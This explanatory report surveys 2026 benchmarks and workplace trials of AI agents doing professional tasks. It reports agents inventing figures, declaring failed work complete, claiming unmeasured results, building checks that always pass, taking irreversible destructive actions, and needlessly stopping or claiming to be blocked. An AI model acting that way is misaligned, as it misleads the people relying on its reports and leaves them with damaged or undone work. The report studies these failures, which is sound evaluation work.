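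### A newer version with higher scores

The current leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, uses 122 public tasks. In November 2026 Gemini 4 Carbon led with a pass rate of 45.9% and a mean score of 77.4%. Only two of the tasks are in law and 19 are in business and finance, so the scores provide little evidence about legal work.

As with APEX-Agents, some of the rise comes from the new version. On Snorkel AI's archived leaderboard, *Agents' Last Exam*, Opus 5.5 passed 38.2% of the tasks and GPT-6 Astra passed 34.2%. On version 1.1, with the same scaffolds, Opus 5.5 passed 43.4% and Astra 42.6%. Astra's percentages are consistent with 52 successes on each version, out of the 152 tasks in the paper and then out of 122. If so, its gain of about eight points could come just from the removal of tasks it had failed.

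The archived scores are therefore a better guide to progress. On what seems to be nearly the same set of tasks, the best pass rate rose from 24.0% in the paper to 38.2% for Opus 5.5. This 14.2-point gain is large for a few months, but smaller than the 22-point difference between the paper and the current leaderboard.

### A simulated day at work

File-based tasks leave out much of what makes a job hard to delegate. *WorkWorlds* (2026) describes the worlds in APEX-Agents as projects rather than companies. They have no dates, and every task draws on the same pool of files, whereas a real employee sees only some of a company's records and has to notice when they change.

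*ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) presents a test that comes closer to a job. It simulates 56 companies, each with a nine-hour workday, nine business systems, and 15 colleagues. The company handbook consists of 29 documents, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026). The agent has to handle routine duties while advancing a project that involves several departments. The agent can't do some parts of the project itself, so it must ask colleagues in time and follow up. New events during the day may change what is most urgent.

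Software checks whether the agent achieved the required results, met the time limits and avoided prohibited actions. An agent completes a workday only if it meets every responsibility and does nothing prohibited. By contrast, APEX-Agents grades the output, and its researchers counted unwanted file deletions separately.

Claude Fable 5.2 completed 39 of the 56 workdays (69.6%) and Gemini 4 Carbon completed 31 (55.4%), while 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%. Because there were only 56 workdays, Fable 5.2's score has a standard error of about 6 points, and a test on another 56 companies could give a noticeably different result. But the gap between the two leaders and most of the other models is far too large to be due to chance.

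The 69.6% figure doesn't show how the other 17 days went wrong. An office manager would want to know, because an agent that forgot to answer a colleague may only need a reminder, but the manager would have to restrict the access of one that approved a payment against the rules. The figure also doesn't measure the share of a real employee's days that an agent could cover, since the researchers checked that every simulated day was solvable, and simulated colleagues are probably easier to reach and more consistent than real ones.

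Agents have done much worse in a simulated engineering company. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) describes 101 programming assignments in which the agent starts with a short handoff note and has to get the remaining requirements from records and 26 colleagues. The two leading models passed about 63% of the tests of new behaviour but completed fewer than 8% of the assignments.

When the researchers gave Seed Evolving and GPT-6 Astra all the requirements at the start, the share of tests passed rose by about 16 points, but the share of completed assignments didn't change. Claude Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions to the right colleague but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. Agents left some questions unanswered and some work unfinished. Of the requirements that they reported as complete, 31% failed their tests, so a manager who relied on their progress reports would have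 overestimated how much was done.

### How very hard tasks lower the score

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip and AI industries, released a test called GDPx on 2 November 2026. The test covers 11 fields, including finance, law, chip design, biology and cybersecurity. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reports that the best model scored 12% and that nearly every model scored exactly zero in finance and law.

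This is compatible with the 82.4% on APEX-Agents, which also covers finance and law, mainly because GDPx was meant to contain tasks at the edge of what models can do. GDPx discusses how hard it is to write tasks that the best models solve less than 20% of the time. If every task in a test meets that condition, those models' average score must be below 20%, whatever share of an ordinary lawyer's work they can do.

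Suppose an agent always completes 800 of 1,000 legal tasks and completes each of the other 200 10% of the time. It would score about 82% on a random sample of all 1,000 tasks and 10% on a test of only the difficult 200. Both scores are accurate, but only the first would help a law firm decide what to delegate.

JobBench, by contrast, keeps only tasks on which several agents together passed more than 90% of the rubrics. Very hard tasks leave room to measure further progress, but the finance and law tasks in GDPx are too hard to rank today's models, because scores of zero don't show which model is closest to succeeding.

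The creators also chose the fields for their potential to earn AI companies money. They deliberately left out government, real estate and insurance, arguing that a general test shouldn't follow each sector's share of the economy. Despite its name, GDPx therefore doesn't estimate what share of GDP agents could produce. Kan and colleagues say that Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra lost points in cybersecurity, biology and alignment because their safety filters sometimes intervened. These filters can't explain the zeros in finance and law.

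Other finance tests from autumn 2026 show how much scores depend on the choice of tasks. On MBABench 2.0, in which agents build financial models in spreadsheets, the best pass rate was 15.8%. Snorkel AI lists a best score of 25.1% on its own SnorkelFinance 2.0, which covers analysis and compliance. Mercor reported that Opus 5.5 led APEX-Accounting with 61.8%. Across finance tests, reported scores therefore range from zero to over 60%. Scores can also depend on the scaffold. GPT-6 Astra scored 15.8% on MBABench in Codex but 7.9% in ChatGPT.

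### Comparing the results

| Test and date | Task length | What counts as a pass | Best score | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents, January 2026 | 1.8 hours (experts' estimate) | Every criterion met | 24.0% | Gemini 3 Flash |
| APEX-Agents 1.1, September 2026 | Multi-hour | Every criterion met, no hedging | 75.5% | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| APEX-Agents 1.1, October 2026 | Multi-hour | Every criterion met, no hedging | 82.4% | Gemini 4 Argon |
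| Legal Agent Benchmark (Vals AI), October 2026 | Not stated | Every criterion met, average of two judges | 27.1% | Gemini 4 Argon |
| Agents' Last Exam, mid-2026 | Hours to weeks | Full marks | 24.0% | GPT-5.5 |
| Agents' Last Exam 1.1, November 2026 | Hours to weeks | Full marks | 45.9% | Gemini 4 Carbon |
| GDPx, November 2026 | Varies by field | Unclear | 12% | Probably Claude Opus 5.5 |
| ORGWorld, December 2026 | A simulated nine-hour day | Every duty met, nothing prohibited done | 69.6% | Claude Fable 5.2 |

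Only the two rows for APEX-Agents 1.1 allow a direct comparison between models. The margins of error are 4.7 points for Sonnet 5.5 and 4.3 for Gemini 4 Argon, so Argon probably leads, but its lead could be smaller than it looks. Comparing either row with January's 24.0% overstates progress because the benchmark was revised, and the same is true of the two rows for Agents' Last Exam.

Scores from different tests don't show which kind of work is easier for agents. The two scores of 24.0% are a coincidence, since one is for questions about a banking, consulting or legal project and the other is for specialists' projects in 55 fields. The table also can't show how performance changes with task length, because the hours for APEX-Agents are estimates of a professional's working time, while the nine hours in ORGWorld are the length of the simulated day. The 69.6% score on ORGWorld doesn't mean that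 agents handle a full day in an office better than a single legal assignment.

The number of criteria per task could explain most of the difference between Gemini 4 Argon's results of 82.4% and 27.1%, so the gap may not mean that it is much worse at law than at banking and consulting. The original APEX-Agents tasks had about four criteria each, while the legal results are consistent with rubrics of 35 or more. Argon met 96.3% of criteria on the legal tasks. If criteria were independent, an agent with that rate would pass about 86% of tasks with four criteria and 27% of tasks with 35.

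## Errors agents make in multi-step professional work

An agent can be good at every part of a long assignment and still get most assignments wrong. If an assignment has n steps and each one succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that the whole assignment succeeds is

pⁿ

An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time has about a 36% chance of completing 20 steps without a mistake (0.95²⁰). At 99% per step, the chance is about 82% (0.99²⁰), and succeeding nine times out of ten would require about 99.5% per step. This formula explains why long tasks are hard, but it holds only if agents never repair a mistake, all steps are equally difficult, and one mistake doesn't affect the next.

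### Recovery, weak steps and early misreadings

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and bioinformatics. In the software runs, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. For computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Mistakes come in clusters, often because later steps build on the first mistake.

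After a first mistake, agents still solved the task in 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never noticed the mistake. Recovery depended heavily on feedback. Software agents overlooked most of their mistakes but still solved the task 72% of the time, because tests exposed the problem and confirmed the repair. Computer-use agents usually noticed that something was wrong but solved the task only 19% of the time.

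If agents make a mistake on 3.0% of steps, a software run of average length (28 steps) has about a 43% chance of containing no mistake. If agents recover from their mistakes in 72% of the other runs, they finish roughly 84% of tasks, twice what the formula predicts. The true figure is lower because some runs fail without any single decisive mistake. The formula is probably more accurate for much office work, since a legal memo or a budget has nothing like a failing test to reveal mistakes.

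Some steps are also much harder than others. *EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on tasks in 26 engineering programs. When a task required passing files from one program to another, only 6 of 168 runs succeeded. In one failure, an import lost the scale of a drawing, and in another, a table of circuit-board parameters had the wrong column name. The researchers also let the models choose the programs and the order of work for four of these design problems. Successful runs rose from 0 to 13 out of 28, although part of the gain may come from simpler grading, which covered only the final design.

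A single weak step can matter more than the average success rate across steps. Suppose an assignment has 20 steps, and an agent succeeds 99% of the time on 19 of them but only 50% of the time on the other. The agent finishes about 41% of assignments. If a person takes over the weak step and always gets it right, about 83% are finished. A manager who knows where an agent tends to fail can therefore gain a lot by assigning a small part of the work to a person.

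Errors are harder to deal with when an agent misreads the instructions early in a task. In *MBABench-2.0*, Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026) had agents build financial models in spreadsheets from written instructions. Some agents gave employees who were paid every two weeks a full month's salary each payday. Even if every later formula were right, the payroll costs, profit and cash would still be wrong. Misread instructions accounted for 44% of the attempts with wrong answers, more than any other kind of error.

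### Conflicts between sources

An agent has to compare documents to catch the conflicts that Li and colleagues planted in JobBench's files, such as a town's letter that misdescribes a court case. Conflicts in ordinary office records are more mundane. For example, one email asks for a report, and a later one shows that somebody has already sent it.

*AutoBuddy* (Chen, Madrigal Diaz et al., 2026) simulated a company's mail, chat, calendars, files and business systems. It gave 17 models the accounts of 44 employees and asked them to find and complete each person's outstanding work, 120 tasks in all. The accounts also contained requests that someone had already answered. Across all runs, agents listed 2,304 of these requests and treated 43% as still open. The rate was 9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 88% for Grok 4.7.

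Grok 4.7 still had the fourth-best overall score because the scoring of completed tasks doesn't penalise redundant work. That work might be harmless if an agent sends the same report twice, but paying the same invoice twice would cost an office money.

Agents can also make errors when two sources use the same term for different things. In the spreadsheet test, an agent compared a gross profit that included other operating income with a budget figure that excluded it. The difference between the two numbers is meaningless, even if the agent copied both correctly. Poeltl and colleagues classify this error as a lack of professional judgment, a category that caused 28% of the wrong attempts.

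Agents also see conflicts that aren't there. In the simulated company, two requests on the same day often concerned the same customer account. Agents took them for contradictory rules and asked which to follow, although each was a separate job. In 28.9% of their attempts at business-system tasks, agents stopped to ask or reported that they were blocked.

### Issues nobody raised

Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) announcement for tax work describes a client, Anna, who moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asks whether closing its sale in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for taxes. American homeowners can exclude up to $250,000 of gains from tax if they lived in the home for at least two of the five years before the sale. The agent correctly told Anna that both dates satisfy this rule.

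Anna must sell her condo no later than August 2027 to qualify for the tax exclusion, which could be worth up to $37,500 to her at a tax rate of 15%. Her last two years living there began in August 2022, and the five-year period before the sale must include both of them. OpenAI's Astra left out this deadline in all five of its attempts, while Anthropic's Opus mentioned it in all five.

A good adviser would have told Anna about the omitted point. It would make no difference if she sold on either of her planned dates, but it would matter if the sale fell through and she waited another seven months for a better offer, believing she had already checked the tax position.

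DAYJOB: Tax has 50 assignments with a total of 1,789 files. The median assignment has 30 files and the largest has 123. In one assignment, the client believes that the company, which services industrial silos, operates only in Alabama, but a crew log lists jobs in five states. The agent has to notice this and consider whether the company owes taxes outside Alabama.

An attempt passes if it meets at least 95% of the criteria. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 10.8% of the time, Claude Fable 5.1 9.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 9.2%. These percentages are consistent with five attempts at each of the 50 assignments, with 27, 24 and 23 passes out of 250. If so, the ranking depends on differences of four passes or fewer.

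The criteria cover calculations, evidence and the finished document as well as whether the agent caught important issues, so the low scores don't measure how often agents miss those issues. An agent can also meet a 95% threshold despite a serious omission. With 40 equally weighted criteria, for example, it could fail two and still pass.

Surge AI also sells AI companies training services and access to experts, so it benefits if those companies believe that agents need more of both. It chose which cases to describe, too. Both facts are reasons not to treat 10.8% as the share of tax work that agents can do. Anna's case can still be taken seriously because anyone can check the deadline against the tax rule.

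Results are very different on another tax test, Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench*, which consists of research questions about American corporate tax. Fable 5.1 led in September 2026 with 77.64%. Part of the gap probably comes from the scoring, but the questions also specify what the agent should investigate.

The simulated company provides some evidence of how well agents find work without a prompt. Of the 120 tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 missed about 60, Claude Opus 5.5 about six, and GPT-6.1 Sol one or two. Strong agents can evidently search a mailbox well. But each of those tasks was recorded somewhere in the workspace, while nobody had written down Anna's August deadline. The agent had to think of applying the rule to a date she hadn't asked about.

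### Incomplete data accepted as complete

A database query may return only the first two of fifteen records without any warning. A similar problem arose in the GPT-6 Astra pilot at Epoch AI, where the agent presented blank answers as a finding. *OCCUBENCH* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents cope with such gaps on 382 tasks from 100 professional scenarios, including hospital triage, customs processing and train dispatch.

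Hospitals don't allow this kind of test on their live systems, so a language model simulates the software. The researchers give the model a description of the workplace, a starting state and a list of tools. When the agent calls a tool, such as one that lists free rooms, the simulator returns a result and tracks what has changed. An automated checker then compares the whole run with a rubric.

The researchers next had the simulator introduce faults. Some were explicit errors, such as a timeout or a message that the service was unavailable. Others were silent, meaning the reply looked normal but lacked fields, stopped after one or two items, or contained old values. By default, a run had two faults, each lasting two consecutive tool calls, and the agent could get the correct data by asking again later.

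| Condition | Average completion rate of nine models |
|---|---|
| No faults | 67.5% |
| Explicit errors | 62.6% |
| Silent faults | 53.4% |
| Both kinds | 54.4% |

Silent faults lowered performance by 14.1 points on average, while explicit errors lowered it by 4.9. All nine models did worse with silent faults than with explicit errors. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, completed 68.1% of tasks when it received error messages and 53.9% when data went missing.

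In one task, the agent had to assess whether a 15-unit apartment building earned enough to satisfy its lender, which required income of at least 1.20 times the debt payments. The system returned records for only two units. Kimi K2.5 detected the gap and repeated the request, but the fault was still active and it received the same two records. It then extrapolated from those two units to the other 13 and calculated a ratio of 1.72. The correct ratio was 1.19, so the building failed the test. Opus 4.6 also repeated the request, received all 15 records and got the right answer.

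Opus was partly lucky, because the fault had ended by its second request. Kimi's error was to guess at the 13 missing records and pass a building that should have failed. It could have requested the records a third time or reported that they were missing.

The scores are somewhat uncertain because they depend partly on which model simulates the software. When GPT-5.2 replaced Gemini 3 Flash as the simulator, the average score of eight agents fell from 67.9% to 29.3%, because GPT-5.2 invented empty hospital rooms, left staff off a roster and made up a rule about returns. With Qwen 3.5 Plus, the average was 63.4% and the ranking changed little. Some silent faults may also be impossible to detect. With the information that a building has 15 units, an agent can detect that a list of two is incomplete, but it may have no way to tell that a single price is out of date. The 14.1-point loss therefore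 probably overstates how careless the agents were.

### Invented data and results

In a study from October 2025, an agent had to copy figures from scanned bills into a spreadsheet. It couldn't read the bills, so it made up plausible numbers and delivered the spreadsheet without mentioning this. Another agent had trouble extracting figures from the company reports a user had supplied, so it searched the web for reports and used those instead.

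Both cases come from Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, who compared people and agents on the same 16 tasks. The tasks, such as checking attendance records and designing a logo, covered data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. The researchers hired three qualified freelancers per task through Upwork, recorded their screens, mouse clicks and keystrokes, and let them use any software they liked. The four agents were ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and the open-source OpenHands running on either GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4. People made 48 attempts in total and agents made 64.

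Programs checked each result at several stages. The agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the freelancers'. On tasks that both completed, agents took 88.3% less time. The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task, while OpenHands cost $0.94 with GPT-4o (96.2% less) and $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4 (90.4% less). These costs leave out the time someone would need to find and correct the numbers the agents invented.

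Freelancers and agents went through mostly the same broad stages but worked differently within them. Agents wrote code for nearly everything, even logos and slides, so they often didn't see what they were making. The freelancers mixed spreadsheets, design programs and code, and the skilled ones frequently checked intermediate results. They also did useful things nobody had requested, such as making a web page work on phones.

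About a quarter of the human attempts involved AI tools. Freelancers who used AI for particular steps were 24.3% faster than those who used none, while those who handed it the whole task were 17.7% slower, partly because they had to check and debug its work. Going by the study's percentages, however, freelancers handed over the whole task in only about three attempts. In a separate trial, a person found and gathered the files, which Manus had failed to do, and the agent then completed the analysis correctly. Together they took 68.7% less time than a person working alone.

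Wang and colleagues describe fabrication as common but don't report how often it happened. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (August 2026) provides counts for eight models on 100 research tasks. Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus invented results in only 3 tasks each and GPT in 6, but Qwen did so in 36. Made-up methods or citations were more common, ranging from 14 tasks for Claude Opus to 66 for GPT, so a model that rarely invents results can still misreport how it reached them.

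Each model overclaimed on between 69 and 88 tasks, drawing conclusions that went further than its evidence. A reader is more likely to see a real result with an exaggerated interpretation than a result with no evidence to support it.

### Unfinished work presented as finished

In one engineering run, the agent cut a channel into the wrong face of a device that carries tiny amounts of fluid, then reported that the design met all requirements. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol declared success in 87% of its failures and Claude Opus 5 did so in 74%. GPT-5.6 Sol failed outright on about 60% of its tasks, so it declared faulty work complete in roughly half of all its runs.

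The share for Gemini 3.7 Flash was only 40%, but this doesn't show that it was more honest, because it more often ran out of its allowed turns before it could declare anything. In most of these cases, an agent may have failed to detect its own error rather than knowingly concealed a missing step. The client receives a faulty part either way.

A rarer error is reporting a task as done without making any relevant change, which agents in the simulated company did in 5.3% of attempts. The rate was highest for small models, at 27.5% for GPT-5.4 mini and 14.8% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. GPT-5.4 mini once cited its own reply in an old email thread as proof that it had handled a new request.

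Agents can also skip a check and report its result anyway. In a fish farm simulation, Qwen 3.5 Plus mixed the water in a deep basin, which risked stirring up toxic substances from the bottom. It then reported that ammonia had "remained low" without measuring it again.

Some newer models make the opposite error and stop when they could continue. GPT-6.1 Sol found nearly all the tasks in the simulated company but stopped to ask a question or reported itself blocked on 41.0% of those it attempted, compared with 7.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. Three of the tasks required a summary of a risk ledger. GPT-6.1 Sol requested more material every time, while Opus 5.5 completed all nine of its attempts with the material available. A needless question is easier to deal with than a false report, and in a real office a colleague could answer it in a minute. But an agent that interrupts on two tasks out of five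 leaves its manager with much of the work.

### Which errors have become rarer

The agents in the 2025 comparison are far behind current ones, and calculation errors have declined the most since then. In July 2025, *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) found that the best models got fewer than a third of simplified American tax returns right. They misused tax tables, made calculation errors and misjudged eligibility. By the end of September 2026, GPT-6 Sol calculated 95.0% of amounts exactly on PolicyEngine's *PolicyBench*, which covers taxes and benefits for 100 households.

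Comparing the two figures exaggerates the progress, because one counts whole returns and the other counts individual amounts. The household test covers 18 kinds of amount. If each has an independent 95% chance of being right, a household has a 40% chance of having all 18 right (0.95¹⁸). Agents still clearly calculate much better than they used to. Calculation was also the easiest category for nearly every model in Vals AI's tax test. Filing-ready documents and questions about which rule takes precedence were the hardest.

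AI agents have made the same progress on well-defined accounting work. Barton (2026), in *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, reports that 12 junior accountants averaged about 37% on four simplified tasks, while Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts. The accountants usually took 30 minutes to three hours, and Claude took less than ten minutes each time. Barton works for Mercor, which sells expert-made training tasks. The comparison also leaves out the parts of accounting that require working out what the problem is.

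Invented sources also seem to be less of a problem, at least in office work. In the simulated company, 99.6% of the records that agents cited existed. Their quotations were less reliable. Every quotation was word for word on only 84% of the tasks that agents listed.

Errors of misreading and judgment have been more persistent. The spreadsheet test includes 12 agents that combine Claude or GPT models with different scaffolds, and eight that use Gemini, Grok, Kimi or Qwen. Poeltl and colleagues found that the Claude and GPT agents made far fewer errors than the other eight in building and delivering their workbooks, but no fewer errors of misreading or judgment. In one task, seven agents made no arithmetic mistake but misread the question, giving a company's balance of share capital (933.6 million) instead of its movement in the cash-flow statement (26.4 million).

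### What a reviewer can see

Some failures are obvious as soon as someone opens the file. Poeltl and colleagues attributed 15% of wrong spreadsheets to delivery and technical failures, mostly blank answer cells and formulas that showed an error. The early Remote Labor Index results included empty files and eight-second videos, which are just as easy to reject.

Other errors take a few minutes to find if the reviewer has the original request or source. Opus 5.5 once shared a document with one colleague instead of three external contacts, and anyone could catch this by comparing the request with the list of recipients. A reviewer can find an invented figure by checking one scanned bill. The two missing-data answers for the apartment building look equally professional, but a reviewer who asks how many units the calculation used will quickly find the problem.

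To find the payroll error, a reviewer has to reread the instructions and redo part of the model. The workbook's own checks may not help. GPT-6 Astra set a forecast to the average of the past five years, then added a check that the forecast lay between the lowest and highest of those years, which is true of any average. In another workbook, Grok 4.6 built a master check that counted cells containing the word "FAIL". It did not count cells in which the check itself had broken, so it could still show "OK".

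Some problems can't be seen in the deliverable. In the fish farm run, a reviewer could tell only from the log that the agent never took the second measurement. In a software run, an agent that had run out of disk space deleted the only copy of a long experiment and then completed its task. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in all, 75% of them irreversible, and the agent almost never acknowledged the risk. Logs are also tedious to review because checking the last step is often not enough. The last step looked correct in 84.1% of failed software and computer-use runs. The researchers asked six leading models to find the first mistake, and the best model found it in 26.8% of software runs and 32.3% of computer-use runs.

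The omission of Anna's deadline is even harder to catch, because every statement in the advice she received was true. A reviewer who checked each statement against the tax rules would have approved the advice. To notice the missing deadline, the reviewer would have to consider independently what could go wrong with the sale, which is most of the work of advising her.

Errors made by better agents tend to take longer to find. Faults in building or delivering the workbook caused 47% of the wrong spreadsheets from the weaker group of agents but 13% of those from Claude and GPT agents. A wrong workbook from a stronger agent is therefore more likely to open properly, look complete and contain a mistake that people can find only by going back to the instructions.

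## Agents in organisations' actual work

An organisation can test an agent without building a benchmark by giving it some of the organisation's own tasks and deciding whether to use the results. Epoch AI did this in February, October and November 2026. Other researchers have recorded what happens to AI-made work after colleagues, clients or courts receive it.

### Three tasks in February 2026

*How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes a trial by Anson Ho, a senior researcher at Epoch AI. He picked three tasks that staff had already done, mostly from his own job, and spent 30 to 60 minutes on each trying to get an agent to do it. He counted an attempt as a success only if he would use the result. No agent succeeded at any of the three tasks.

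One task was to rebuild the website for GATE, Epoch's economic model of AI automation, which has more than forty adjustable parameters. Claude Code had access to the paper, the original site and a list of the graphs to include. It quickly produced a working website, but many of the site's predictions were far from the real model's. For example, economic growth in the main scenario was much too low. Visitors who had never seen the original would have had little reason to doubt the graphs.

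Ho also asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write a newsletter article on how well people had forecast AI progress in 2025, using a survey's questions and results. The first draft had no graphs and left out some of the questions. It also gave no evidence for its explanation of why forecasters had underestimated progress in cybersecurity. Ho gave the model about forty comments over two rounds. It added graphs and links, but the article still had so many small errors that he preferred to start from scratch.

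The last task, which takes Ho about two hours, was to move a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch's website and to Substack, a newsletter platform. Claude, working in a browser, struggled to copy the text. OpenAI's browser agent, ChatGPT Atlas, copied the main text to Substack but left out some footnotes and made up the others. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the garbled article to more than ten thousand subscribers.

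Epoch AI published Ho's forecasts with the results. He gave AI a 5% to 10% chance of managing each task by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by dates ranging from late 2027 to early 2029, depending on the task. He expected AI to manage the article last, although he finds writing one easier than building the website.

### Eleven tasks in October

The October study was larger and more systematic. According to Mantell and Stewart, its 11 tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each of the six models had its own workspace and Google account, roughly the context a new employee would get. Each model attempted every task once without human help, for a total of 66 attempts.

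Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which scored highest by meeting 65% of rubric items, did best on coding and data analysis. They did worse when they had to infer a pattern from examples or use judgment. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, struggled even with the well-defined tasks.

A basic chart mostly has to show the right data correctly, and Fable 5.1 does this well enough that Hong and colleagues dropped the task from the test. A good graphic also depends on what the designer leaves out. When Fable 5.1 designed one, it had many examples of Epoch's style but crammed in so much information that the result was hard to read. An Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple chart.

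GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment went wrong because the agent set too low a token budget, the limit on how much text a model may produce. A model that reasons at length can use up its budget before it writes an answer. In the pilot, 22% of the runs ended with a blank, and the agent mistook these blanks for a finding.

An invented example shows how much this can distort a result. Suppose a model would answer 90% of questions correctly without the limit. If the limit cuts off 22% of its runs at random and blank answers count as wrong, its measured accuracy falls to about 70% (0.78 × 0.90). In practice, the limit would probably cut off more of the hard questions, because models reason about them for longer. The model would then seem to fail at hard problems, which is what a reader would expect.

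### Why 65% is a fail at Epoch

Epoch's threshold for handing a task over to AI is 100%, because anything less still takes up an employee's time. Hong and colleagues suggest that this is one reason AI's economic impact lags behind its test scores. A model can improve for months without reaching the threshold on any task, then reach it on several at once.

This is a sensible standard for full automation, but a deliverable can fall short of it and still save time. Hong and colleagues accept that such output can be helpful. The test is also stricter than ordinary office practice because Ho usually gets plenty of comments on his own drafts, while the agents in October got none. Opus 4.5 did get comments in February, but its article still fell short.

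Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra top Epoch's index of general AI capability, but they too fell short when Hong tested them in November. A company therefore can't assume that the highest-ranked model is ready to take over a given task.

Epoch found a similar gap in a separate test of AI research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. In the paper's method, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The agents' best efforts achieved 15% of that method's performance gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. In their subtitle, Owen and Bye warn that AI cannot yet automate AI R&D but will claim that it can.

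### How far Epoch's results apply elsewhere

Epoch's staff know what their work is for, and an outside grader can't easily match that knowledge. They can tell when a graphic is too cluttered for their readers or when an experiment would mislead them. If they wouldn't publish an agent's deliverable, the agent can't replace an employee on that task at Epoch.

The results are much less informative about other organisations. Eleven tasks are a small sample. If a model's scores vary by about 25 points from task to task, which is a guess, the standard error of its average is about 7.5 points (25 ÷ √11). Fable 5.1 and Astra could therefore differ in ability even though they tied. With one attempt per task, the study also can't measure consistency.

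An organisation that grades its own work may also be biased. Employees who judge whether AI can do their jobs have a reason to be strict, but Epoch also has a reputation for measuring AI accurately, which it would damage by understating what agents can do. Having outside graders compare unlabelled work by agents and employees would help show whether the grading is biased.

Skill in using AI also differs between workplaces. Ho believes he uses AI more than 99% of people do, but says some programmers get much more out of it than he can. He recommends that people in other fields try the same exercise with their own work. A small accounting firm could do this in a week, and would probably learn more about its own work from the result than from Epoch's 65%.

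### Accepted, corrected and rejected work

Software projects keep unusually good records of what happens to an agent's work. A programmer proposes a change in a pull request, and the project's maintainers can accept it, ask for corrections or reject it. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 567 pull requests that programmers made with Claude Code in 157 open-source projects.

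Maintainers accepted 83.8% of them, and 54.9% of those needed no further changes. Multiplying the two percentages gives the outcomes for all the pull requests:

| Outcome | Share of pull requests |
|---|---|
| Accepted without changes | 46% |
| Accepted after changes | 38% |
| Not accepted | 16% |

More than half of the agent's work needed changes or never made it into the project, so the 83.8% alone could mislead a manager into thinking that the agent rarely needed help. Even the 46% probably overstates how well the agent did, because programmers decide which changes to submit and the records leave out whatever they discarded or fixed beforehand. Acceptance also doesn't prove that the code was right, because a maintainer can miss a bug.

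These agents are also more than a year old, and agents have improved most visibly at coding, so the exact shares are out of date. The distinction between accepted work and work accepted unchanged still matters for any office that wants to keep its own records.

### Time saved and time spent checking

People are poor judges of how much time AI saves them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or forbade the use of AI for each task.

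The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but tasks took them 19% longer with it. Even afterwards, they believed it had cut their time by 20%.

The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their working time reviewing and cleaning up its output. The time they spent on rejected suggestions was mostly wasted. They also knew their projects so well that AI could help them less than it could help a newcomer.

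The slowdown no longer applies to current tools. In February 2026 METR published results from a second trial, begun in August 2025. Programmers who had taken part in the first trial now finished tasks about 18% faster with AI, although the margin of error ran from 38% faster to 9% slower. METR thought this was probably an underestimate, because some programmers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Models have improved a great deal since then. The gap between people's estimates and the measured times is still a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much time they save.

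Codreanu and colleagues (2026), from Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for *AI in Science*. Nearly half used AI every day, and they said it saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week.

About 41% also said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI speeds up some stages of research, the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing and checking. For example, a biologist who gets twenty plausible hypotheses in an afternoon instead of three can still run only a limited number of experiments.

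The scientists estimated the seven hours themselves, so the figure may be too high or too low. The backlog is easier to judge than time saved, but a longer list of ideas isn't necessarily a problem, since a scientist with more hypotheses to choose from may test better ones. It becomes a problem if AI produces ideas and results faster than anyone can tell the good from the bad.

Activity logs from software companies show a similar pattern. Faros AI (2025), which sells software for tracking engineering work, analysed data from more than 10,000 developers for *The AI Productivity Paradox*. Teams that used AI heavily completed 21% more tasks and merged 98% more pull requests, but took 91% longer to review each one. This is a correlation, and teams that adopt AI early may differ from others in many ways, but we would expect this result if AI speeds up writing code more than reviewing it.

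AI can save one person time while leaving someone else to check the work. Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues (2025) use the word "workslop" for AI-made work that looks good but has too little substance to be useful. They surveyed 1,150 full-time American employees for *AI-Generated "Workslop" Is Destroying Productivity*, and 40% said they had received workslop in the past month. Each instance took them nearly two hours on average to deal with.

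These answers are rough, because people had to guess which of their colleagues' work came from AI, and they may have been especially suspicious of a bad report from someone they disliked. Some of the researchers work for BetterUp, which sells coaching to companies. But the survey identifies extra work for colleagues that studies of individual users miss. If an analyst saves an hour on a report and a colleague then spends two hours working out what it means, the analyst will still report saving time.

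### How organisations limit their agents

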